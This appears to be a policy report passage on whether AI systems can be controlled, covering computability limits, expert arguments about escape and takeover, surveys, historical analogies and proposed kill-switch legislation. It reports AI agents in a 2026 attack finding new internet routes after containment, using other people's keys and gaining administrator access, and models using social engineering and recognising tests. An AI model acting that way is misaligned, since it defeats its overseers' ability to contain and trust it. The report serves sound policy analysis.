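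Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than his theorem, which again rules out only a method that works in every case. A chess program that learns a new opening every night never stops changing. But if its moves must pass through a fixed filter that blocks illegal ones, and the program can't alter the filter, a single proof that it makes only legal moves covers every future version. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a program is no longer general. He may well be right, but then the dispute is about how much usefulness a system loses when it can change only in ways that people can check, and computability theory can't settle that. Melo and colleagues report no experiments and had yet to apply their method to a language model.

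An honest checker would have to classify today's leading models as "cannot tell". Developers train them first and try to understand them afterwards, so there is no proof of safety to inspect. This results from how companies build models, and a different method might change it.

### What a minister may infer

A minister may infer that no tool the government could buy will correctly certify every AI system. A licensing scheme therefore needs a rule for systems that no one can certify, and the decision to permit or refuse them is a political choice between the two kinds of downside in the table. Some error is unavoidable if the government permits anything complicated. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students to test marketing claims against Rice's theorem, and officials who buy or license AI systems could use the same lesson. Alfonseca and colleagues note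 that people already use smartphone apps with no formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

The proof does not show that an escaped system is unstoppable. It starts with a machine that is already locked up and concerns when it would be safe to release it, so it has no bearing on whether police will find a stolen model's servers. It also doesn't give a date or a probability. Alfonseca himself told Yuan (2021) that if human-level AI never arrives, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

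The proof's limits are not reassuring either. CSER rejected the claim of impossibility but warned that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice, and that this is a serious source of risk. An adviser may also expect control to fail because AI systems act quickly, copy themselves or are built by companies racing each other. The theorem does not support those reasons, so a minister has to judge them on practical evidence.

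## What practical reasons do experts give for thinking control will fail?

Experts give five practical reasons to expect control to fail: a more capable system will find ways around its overseers, good behaviour in tests proves little, AI systems act faster than institutions decide, copies of a system make mistakes permanent, and competition stops any one developer from holding back. Parts of these arguments concern a superintelligent system, which nobody has built, and parts already apply to agents that companies sell.

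### A more capable opponent

According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell asked AI developers at a conference in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has the same worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that overseers can block only the routes to a forbidden goal that they have thought of, and that a system better at finding routes will find others. If the system pursues such a goal, they argue, its overseers should expect it to succeed.

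On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish 17. A human opponent can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. So if a security team can't think of a way for a system to escape, that is only weak evidence that no way exists. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they add that a strong advantage in only one or two respects, such as speed of thought, might be enough.

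The July attack supports a modest version of this, since the agents found a new route to the internet soon after OpenAI closed the old one. But they were persistent and numerous, not superintelligent. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a far higher standard for superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

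Chess may be a misleading comparison, because both players start with the same pieces. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* points out that an unpractised human could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. An AI system's overseers start with nearly all the pieces, since they own the building, the power supply and the network cables. But they can give this advantage away, and an agent is useful largely because its owner gives it passwords, money and access. Agents can also obtain access that nobody gave them, as the July agents did with other people's keys.

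### Limits that bind any intelligence

Two RAND projects offer a more systematic reply. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can’t Do* (Geist and Moon, 2025) proposes a framework for identifying limits that no intelligence can overcome. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater ask whether engineers can build defences that rely on such limits.

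Some of the limits are physical. Genewein and colleagues note that no signal travels faster than light, that computing takes energy, and that building things takes time. An experiment on a living body or an economy has to run at the speed of the real world if a computer can't simulate it accurately enough. Other limits concern information. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

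Limits on a superintelligence's abilities do not by themselves protect people from it. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of such limits, replied that a superintelligent planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Genewein and colleagues also caution that the known limits are rarely enough to determine whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing.

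Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore look for limits that an engineer can impose directly on an attacker. In their main example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. They assume that AIvan has greater and greater powers, from finding stored encryption keys to discovering new physics. In response, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, Alice and Bob use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message, shared in advance, and never used again.

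The one-time pad is an example of a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Suppose Alice encrypts a three-letter word by shifting each letter a random number of places along the alphabet, and AIvan intercepts "QXB". One possible key turns this into "YES", another turns it into "CAT", and there is a key for each of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings. All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan can learn only the word's length from the intercepted letters, and more computing power would not help.

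AIvan would do better to attack the places where the message is readable, such as Bob's desk. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each added layer of defence makes the attacker use more time, computing power or energy and raises the chance that someone notices, though they do not claim that perfect defence is possible. Layered defence works best for a few valuable things, such as a model's weights or the controls of a dam. It works badly against an agent that is already inside the defences, such as one that handles Bob's post and so has been given the message.

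### Could it persuade someone to let it out?

Even a physically confined AI could get around the defences through people. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a series of text conversations, and some of the people who played his guard agreed to release him. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since shown some readiness to use social engineering in the British tests.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", meaning a way to get round a security system without defeating it. They respond that persuasion is uncertain, that a failed attempt may expose the attacker, and that designers can require several people to act together. Suppose a system opens only if three guards consent, and each independently gives in one time in ten. One attempt would succeed one time in a thousand, and a hundred attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. But even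 if guards reported only one failed attempt in twenty, the chance of making a hundred attempts without being reported would be less than 1%.

These invented figures hold only if the guards' decisions are independent. A convincing forged order from their director might persuade all three at once, and then three guards would be little better than one. An attacker may not need to persuade anyone if someone is careless. Even computers with no internet connection can be vulnerable. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium centrifuges anyway, probably on a USB stick. The limits are real, but their protection depends on people following procedures every day.

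### Good behaviour when little is at stake

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before a system could overpower humanity and a time after. Developers can study and correct a system safely only in the first period, but they need it to behave well in the second. By then it will be more capable, or will have built successors that work differently inside. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they conclude that every lesson from the earlier system depends on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more powerful. The first real test of that theory would come when the system could betray its developers and get away with it.

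A milder version of this problem already applies to agents in use. Models have become better at recognising tests, so a bank can't assume that an agent that behaved well in a trial will behave well with customers' money. Bad behaviour in a test is much more informative than good behaviour, because a model that attacks a real company during a test has shown that it can do so and sometimes will.

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the argument assumes a sharp threshold between the two periods. If capabilities grow gradually, each new model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and developers can learn from failures that people survive. The July attack was such a failure, and OpenAI learned things from it that its tests had missed.

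A related reply is that people needn't align a superintelligence themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people could build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, and that the successor could do the same. How safe this is depends on the number of steps and the reliability of each. If every step had a 99% chance of preserving the original aims and nobody corrected any mistakes, ten steps would preserve them about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 60%. Developers could improve these odds by catching errors between steps, but only if a system with the wrong aims doesn't hide those errors.

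### Faster than institutions decide

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than he does. While he sleeps for eight hours, the company does more than two weeks of round-the-clock work. He still has the right to give orders, but by the time he understands a problem well enough to correct it, his staff have taken thousands of further steps. The essay concludes that control under such conditions would be tenuous at best.

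Today's agents are already fast in this sense. The July attackers gained administrator-level access faster than many organisations can arrange a meeting. But their speed does not explain most of OpenAI's delay in noticing them, because its staff had let the run continue after an alert in June.

AI systems may also improve faster than people can respond. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warned that a system able to modify itself might become superintelligent before anyone noticed. Progress could be slower if more capable systems need data centres and power stations that nobody has built. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay. In the model, construction doesn't hold up the transition to superintelligence if the available computing capacity is eight times what a human-level system requires, but if it is only twice as much, the capacity runs out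 partway and the transition takes longer. These figures are assumptions used to illustrate the model, not forecasts.

Slow construction gives a government more time to see a superintelligence coming, but it doesn't help against a capable agent that can break into a company overnight while running on existing machines. People have to make some decisions about how to respond to such an agent beforehand. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. For instance, a company could let software cut off any agent that creates an administrator account, without waiting for a manager. This would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so the company has to decide in advance how many false alarms it will accept. Automatic rules also cover only the dangers that someone foresaw, which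 leads back to Yudkowsky and Soares's first argument.

### Copies and permanent mistakes

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people must succeed with superintelligence on "the first critical try", so they can't learn from failure as engineers usually do after a bridge collapses. He gives an example from neural networks, where researchers spent decades using a complicated function called a sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds. Only later did they widely adopt a much simpler function that worked better, which replaces negative numbers with zero. He expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to use methods as fragile as the sigmoid.

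One reason a failure of control might be permanent is that AI systems can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system's memory can be copied along with its program, so a copy can keep everything the original had learned. If one copy survives a clean-up, it can start again without relearning any of it. Vermeer examined three global measures against a rogue AI that had already spread, and doubted that existing tools would remove it.

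No agent in the 2026 incidents is known to have copied itself to outside computers. Developers can't recall models they have already published, but the spread of those models has not caused a disaster. An irreversible mistake is catastrophic only if the surviving copies can do enormous damage.

An escaped copy also needs hardware, and it may fall behind newer models. The developer would still have the original and could study it to learn how the copies were likely to behave. Defenders could use the newer models against the copy, and Genewein and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to remain necessary in contests such as cyber-defence. This reply is good for a system near today's level but weaker for one that can do AI research, since an escaped copy could then improve too.

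Hardware will also become a smaller obstacle. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A system that is too expensive for a criminal to run this year could become affordable well before police find every hard drive that holds a copy.

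### Why doesn't one developer stop?

A developer that slows down to make its system safer gives rivals a chance to overtake it. If it expects at least one of them to continue, it has a reason to continue too, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Stopping would lose it customers and influence without preventing the dangerous system from being built. *Why the superintelligent AI agents* includes competition in its case because a race undermines the adoption of strong controls. Human review becomes a bigger handicap as AI systems take over research. If an automated experiment takes an hour, waiting until the next morning for a person to approve each one slows the laboratory enormously.

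Comments made in 2026 by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggest that fear alone won't make a developer stop. According to Hindustan Times, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgement, and his statement does not prove that competition keeps the company going.

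Governments face a similar problem. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that one country could know enough about another's progress to justify starting a war over it. Poor information also makes restraint harder, because a government that has stopped AI development can't easily tell whether its rival has.

However, the argument shows only that a single developer is unlikely to stop alone. An enforceable rule that binds all developers would remove the penalty for caution. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence but thinks they can delay it, and has proposed doing so until 2040.

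However, customers can put some pressure on developers to make AI controllable. Hindustan Times reported that several American banks were restricting what their AI agents could access and reviewing how to stop them. A bank has good reason to pay for an agent it can control, because it bears the loss if the agent empties an account. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

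### Bad engineering, or a distant problem?

Many of the 2026 failures had ordinary causes, such as test systems connected to the internet by mistake. An engineer could reasonably say that AI companies should do their work properly before anyone concludes that control is impossible. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, has called for existing safeguards to cover the system around a model as well as the model itself, and for new safeguards where needed.

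This is a good reason not to treat the incidents as proof of any of the five arguments, but it is less reassuring about the future. Careful engineering is slow and expensive, so a company under competitive pressure may keep making avoidable mistakes. Its safeguards must also keep working as the models improve, and nobody has yet tested them against a system much more capable than today's.

Other sceptics doubt that such a system is near. The American Enterprise Institute summarised a 2025 RAND report that questioned whether making language models larger would lead to human-level AI. Among other flaws, the models were often confident when wrong. Genewein and colleagues think progress might reach a natural limit by the end of the decade, or might keep accelerating. They also take seriously the view, which they credit to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI could be a "normal technology" with effects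 no greater than those of the internet or smartphones.

The technical doubts predate the 2026 attacks, in which agents broke into well-defended systems despite making many mistakes. Persistence can make up for many errors. If the sceptics are right about superintelligence, Russell's question and the fear of a single decisive test lose most of their urgency. But even a normal technology can act overnight, circulate in copies that nobody can recall, and reach the market before it is ready.

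### What would solving alignment change?

*Alignment* means making a system want what its makers intend. *Option control* distinguishes controlling a system's motives, as alignment does, from controlling its options, meaning what it could do if it tried. Only some of the five arguments depend on the system's motives.

| Argument | Does it apply to today's agents? | If alignment were solved |
|---|---|---|
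| More capable opponent | In a weak form | Falls for the makers, but remains for their enemies |
| Uninformative tests | Yes | Falls only if people can confirm that the solution worked |
| Speed | Yes | Remains |
| Permanent copies | Yes for published models | Remains |
| Competition | Yes | Remains |

An aligned superintelligence would have no reason to fight its makers, but it might fight other people on their behalf. If a dictatorship built it, the rest of the world would still face a more capable opponent. Testing would also remain difficult, because a deceptive system and an aligned one could give the same answers. Developers would need another way to tell them apart, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings.

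Loyal staff would help the slow chief executive, but he could still approve a plan he didn't understand, or give a careless order and discover the result too late. Controlling a system's options would help too, since an agent that can't make large payments can't lose a fortune by misunderstanding an instruction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding part of the problem with a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of acting in it. But companies make money from agents because agents act, so a developer that built only explainers would be competing with rivals that sell something more useful.

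A solution to alignment would also have to be applied to every system that mattered. If it made models slower or more expensive, a company that was behind its competitors would be tempted to skip it. Someone who stole or downloaded an aligned model could retrain it for other purposes.

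## How should a government weigh a claim that control is infeasible?

An expert who says that nobody can control an AI system may mean that control is impossible in principle, with known methods, in the time available, or without unacceptable sacrifices. A minister has to find out which the expert means, because the right policy is different in each case.

### Four ways to be infeasible

If control is impossible in principle, more money and time won't help. For example, a government shouldn't pay anyone to look for a checker that can correctly tell whether every program is safe. It can ask for something less ambitious, such as proof that one particular program is safe, or it can forbid the kind of system that would need such a checker.

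An expert who calls control infeasible may only mean that nobody knows how to achieve it yet. Evan Hubinger, for example, said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said that the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. A government that believes him should pay for research and refuse to license a superintelligence until the research succeeds, but his claim gives it no reason to ban the models already on sale.

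A claim about time depends on when a method of control will be ready and when the dangerous system will arrive. Suppose engineers need four years and the system is two years away. Delaying the system by one year would still leave a one-year gap, so the government would have to delay it longer or also speed up the engineers' work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this kind of claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

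People who call control infeasible because it is too expensive accept that it is possible. For example, a company could keep its AI agents off the internet, but customers might stop buying them. An engineer can estimate the cost but has no special authority on whether the public should bear it. The government has to compare the cost with the danger and decide who pays.

People switch between these meanings without noticing. For example, "We can't keep it off the internet" sounds like a technical limit, but it usually means that keeping the system offline would hurt the developer's business.

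### Atomic weapons in 1946

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to consider the control of atomic energy. Its five consultants included David Lilienthal, their chairman, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

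The consultants rejected the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build atomic weapons and let inspectors check. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended while rival countries tried to get ahead of one another. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes inspection as "unworkable as a sole means of control".

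The consultants proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international organisation. Inspection would then be much easier, because any country running its own uranium plant would be in violation, whatever the plant was for. They thought removing national rivalry would make the problem manageable.

The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations that year. The Soviet Union blocked it, then tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments eventually chose a system closer to the one the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but they own their reactors.

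The consultants' exact claim has held up fairly well. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. But the treaty has worked better than a reader in 1946 might have expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and about nine have them today. Inspectors had help from alliances, export controls, spies and the threat of sanctions, so a minister who overlooked the words "as a sole means" in the claim would have given up on a useful tool. Nobody has tested the claim in full, since the treaty let five countries keep their weapons.

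A government can get a second opinion quickly, even on the work of people as eminent as Oppenheimer. The consultants had placed some hope in "denaturing", or mixing nuclear material with something that makes it much harder to use in a bomb. After the public raised questions, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened leading scientists to examine how much safety it offered, according to a statement in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They had met by 9 April, less than two weeks after the report came out.

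### A spare key for the police

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In many messaging services only the sender and recipient have the keys, so the company can't show the police their messages. Governments have repeatedly asked companies to build in a way for officials to read messages, which is called exceptional access. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for which officials would hold a spare key, but later abandoned it.

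When officials revived the idea of guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, 15 computer scientists and security experts replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many of them had written a similar warning in 1997. Access itself is easy to build, but the experts doubted that anyone could provide it without making everybody else's messages much less secure. People often summarise their claim as "secure access is impossible", which leaves out that it was mainly about known methods.

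They argued that exceptional access would make it harder for services to delete old keys, which good services do so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. The extra machinery would add flaws to software that already has many. A store of spare keys would attract criminals and foreign spies. It was also unclear which governments would get access to a service with users all over the world.

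Despite this advice, Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018 passed laws that let officials order companies to help them reach data, although the Australian law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness". After a secret British order in 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to British users instead of building a way in.

So far the experts look right. No design for exceptional access has won general acceptance among cryptographers, and attackers have exploited systems built for lawful wiretapping. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the wiretapping functions of a Greek mobile network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies, including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. Telephone networks differ from encrypted messaging services,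 but these were the kind of failures the experts had predicted. Some police predictions were less accurate, including the "vigorous predictions" Abelson and colleagues recall from the 1990s that investigators would lose access to evidence.

The cryptographers' claim was also easier to test than the AI experts' claim is, because the goal was clear and anyone who disagreed could publish a design and invite others to break it. Nobody can yet run an equivalent test for control of a superintelligence, but officials can arrange one in narrower cases. They can ask a company to describe how it would shut down its agents, then pay outsiders to try to defeat the method.

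### How far do AI experts agree?

The best-known large survey of AI researchers covers a disaster that loss of control might cause, but does not directly cover whether control is feasible. AI Impacts, a research group, has run it since 2016 and published the fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

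In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%.

The researchers behind those averages disagree a lot. A quarter of them answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, as the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* show. Hanania argues that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

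The wording affects the answers too. In 2023 some researchers were asked a narrower version of the question, about disaster caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for disaster from AI advances of any kind. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause, so the difference probably comes from the phrasing or from who happened to get which version. In 2024 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

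Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply. About 760 people put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which is half of those who answered but only 4% of those invited. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results overstate how worried researchers are. But AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Selection can have a very large effect. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

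Other surveys differ in their questions and respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The news site Cybernews polled AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed people who work in national security and reported the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

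| Survey | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Which three of 24 risks concern you most for 2025–2030? | Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%; dangerous capabilities had 21.6% |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Could a self-improving system be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |
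| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national-security professionals, before the 2026 incidents | Has the chance of an AI catastrophe reached your own limit for continuing to push for American leadership? | 61% yes |

The Delphi experts also judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But their definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. The Cybernews poll is the only one in the table from after the July attack, but it included only 103 people. Even a random sample of that size could be off by about ten percentage points.

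Researchers also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% thought faster development over the next five years would be best, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% wanted it slower. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted after the summer, but different samples and questions could also explain the gap.

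A low risk estimate isn't necessarily a reason to do nothing. One commenter on Hanania's article observed that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict the technology. If a forecaster puts the risk at 3% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate no longer applies once a minister relies on it to cancel that regulation. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating their assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for some estimates under specific scenarios of AI progress.

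### The warnings of 2026

The most prominent public warnings of 2026 were that methods for controlling AI are missing and time is short. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed through the United Nations, published its *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Co-chair Maria Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support. The panel's finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*, is much weaker than a proof that control must fail.

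After the July attack, the panel published a brief and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Its definition of loss of control is looser than the one in this report, requiring only that humans be unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system.

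On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including Amodei's, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask it to slow AI down, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So they claimed that the means of slowing down did not yet exist, and proposed to create them.

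In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's extinction estimate of more than 10% within a decade alongside figures of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving named no period in that statement, while Williams was describing the next three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless because they are estimates of different things.

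Amodei's September essay made a more specific prediction. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries;
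- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

In November he went further and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This infeasibility claim deserves the same scrutiny. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The last two explain why he wouldn't want to stop. The first is about the danger of stopping if rivals continue, so it doesn't show that a company or a country can't stop. Irving thinks AI companies overstate the need for coordination and could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

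The White House responded with its Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies joined voluntarily and which encouraged steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could help officials learn sooner that something has gone wrong, but they don't slow development, so they do little to address the concern that there is too little time.

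### How far to trust the speaker

The most obvious reason to doubt a company's claim that control is infeasible is commercial interest. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing. A company that warns the public that its product might soon overpower the internet is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and a rich company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small one. But a company that says its agents are easy to control also has a commercial interest in being believed.

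The people who speak out are not a random sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 current and former AI company employees and had released 12 of the interviews. It found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

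Experts also have no track record of predicting losses of control, because none has happened. Their record of predicting the speed of AI progress is not encouraging. In 2016 researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 they expected it 19 years sooner. Amodei's warning about a botnet is useful partly because officials can check it by September 2027. But if no botnet appears by then, that could mean either that he was wrong about the danger or that the precautions worked.

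Still, company employees know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents' behaviour in June 2026, weeks before the public heard anything. In 2024, The Hill reported on an open letter in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly. Officials who hear only from people free to speak will therefore miss some of the best evidence.

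A warning is more convincing when the speaker would be unlikely to give it if it were false. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI companies really couldn't control their systems. If chief executives would give a warning at 18 of those 20 companies, and at 48 of the other 80 because it attracts attention, only 27% of their warnings would be true. If engineers risk their careers by speaking, so that one would come forward at 10 of the 20 companies but at only 4 of the other 80, 71% of their warnings would be true. These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning that is rare and risky to give can be more convincing than a common one.

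By the same test, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter is weaker evidence than its number of signatures suggests. OpenAI helped write it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so many of the employees who signed were agreeing with their employers. Hubinger's admission that researchers have no plan for superintelligence is stronger evidence because it embarrasses his employer.

### Questions for the expert

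An official doesn't need to understand neural networks to examine an infeasibility claim. These questions should reveal most of what matters:

1. **What would count as control?** An expert who demands certainty may agree that a shutdown within an hour would work nearly every time.
2. **Would ten more years help, or ten times the money, or a less useful product?** If none of them would, the expert is claiming impossibility in principle and should be able to produce a proof.
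3. **Does this method fail only on its own, or also in combination with others?** Inspection turned out to be worth having once governments stopped relying on it alone.
4. **What is the best design so far, and who has broken it?** If nobody has tried to build one, the honest answer is "we don't know".
5. **What have you seen that I haven't, and who else could check it?** The official may first have to free the expert from a confidentiality agreement.
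6. **What happens to you if I believe you?** The answer should cover shares, salary, research grants and reputation.
7. **What should I expect to see within a year if you are right?** A prediction with a date gives the official a reason to trust the expert more or less next time.
8. **Does your estimate assume that governments will act?** If so, the official needs a second estimate for the case in which they don't.
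9. **Is your alternative any more feasible?** Oppenheimer and his colleagues were right that inspection alone would not be enough, but the international authority they wanted in its place never came into existence.

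## What can the law require, and whom can it not reach?

A government that believes control is still possible can require it by law. The most direct attempt so far is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Congress has not passed the bill. The orders would bind companies, so the law would work best while a developer has the only copy of a model.

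### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system that meets three conditions: the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others (for example, through an online service), and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

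A threshold set in dollars will cover fewer models of a given ability each year. Genewein and colleagues estimated that computing costs fall fourfold each year. If that rate held for training, a company could match today's $1 billion model for about $63 million in two years, and the new model would fall below the threshold. The bill requires the department to update its definitions every year, which would let it keep up with falling costs.

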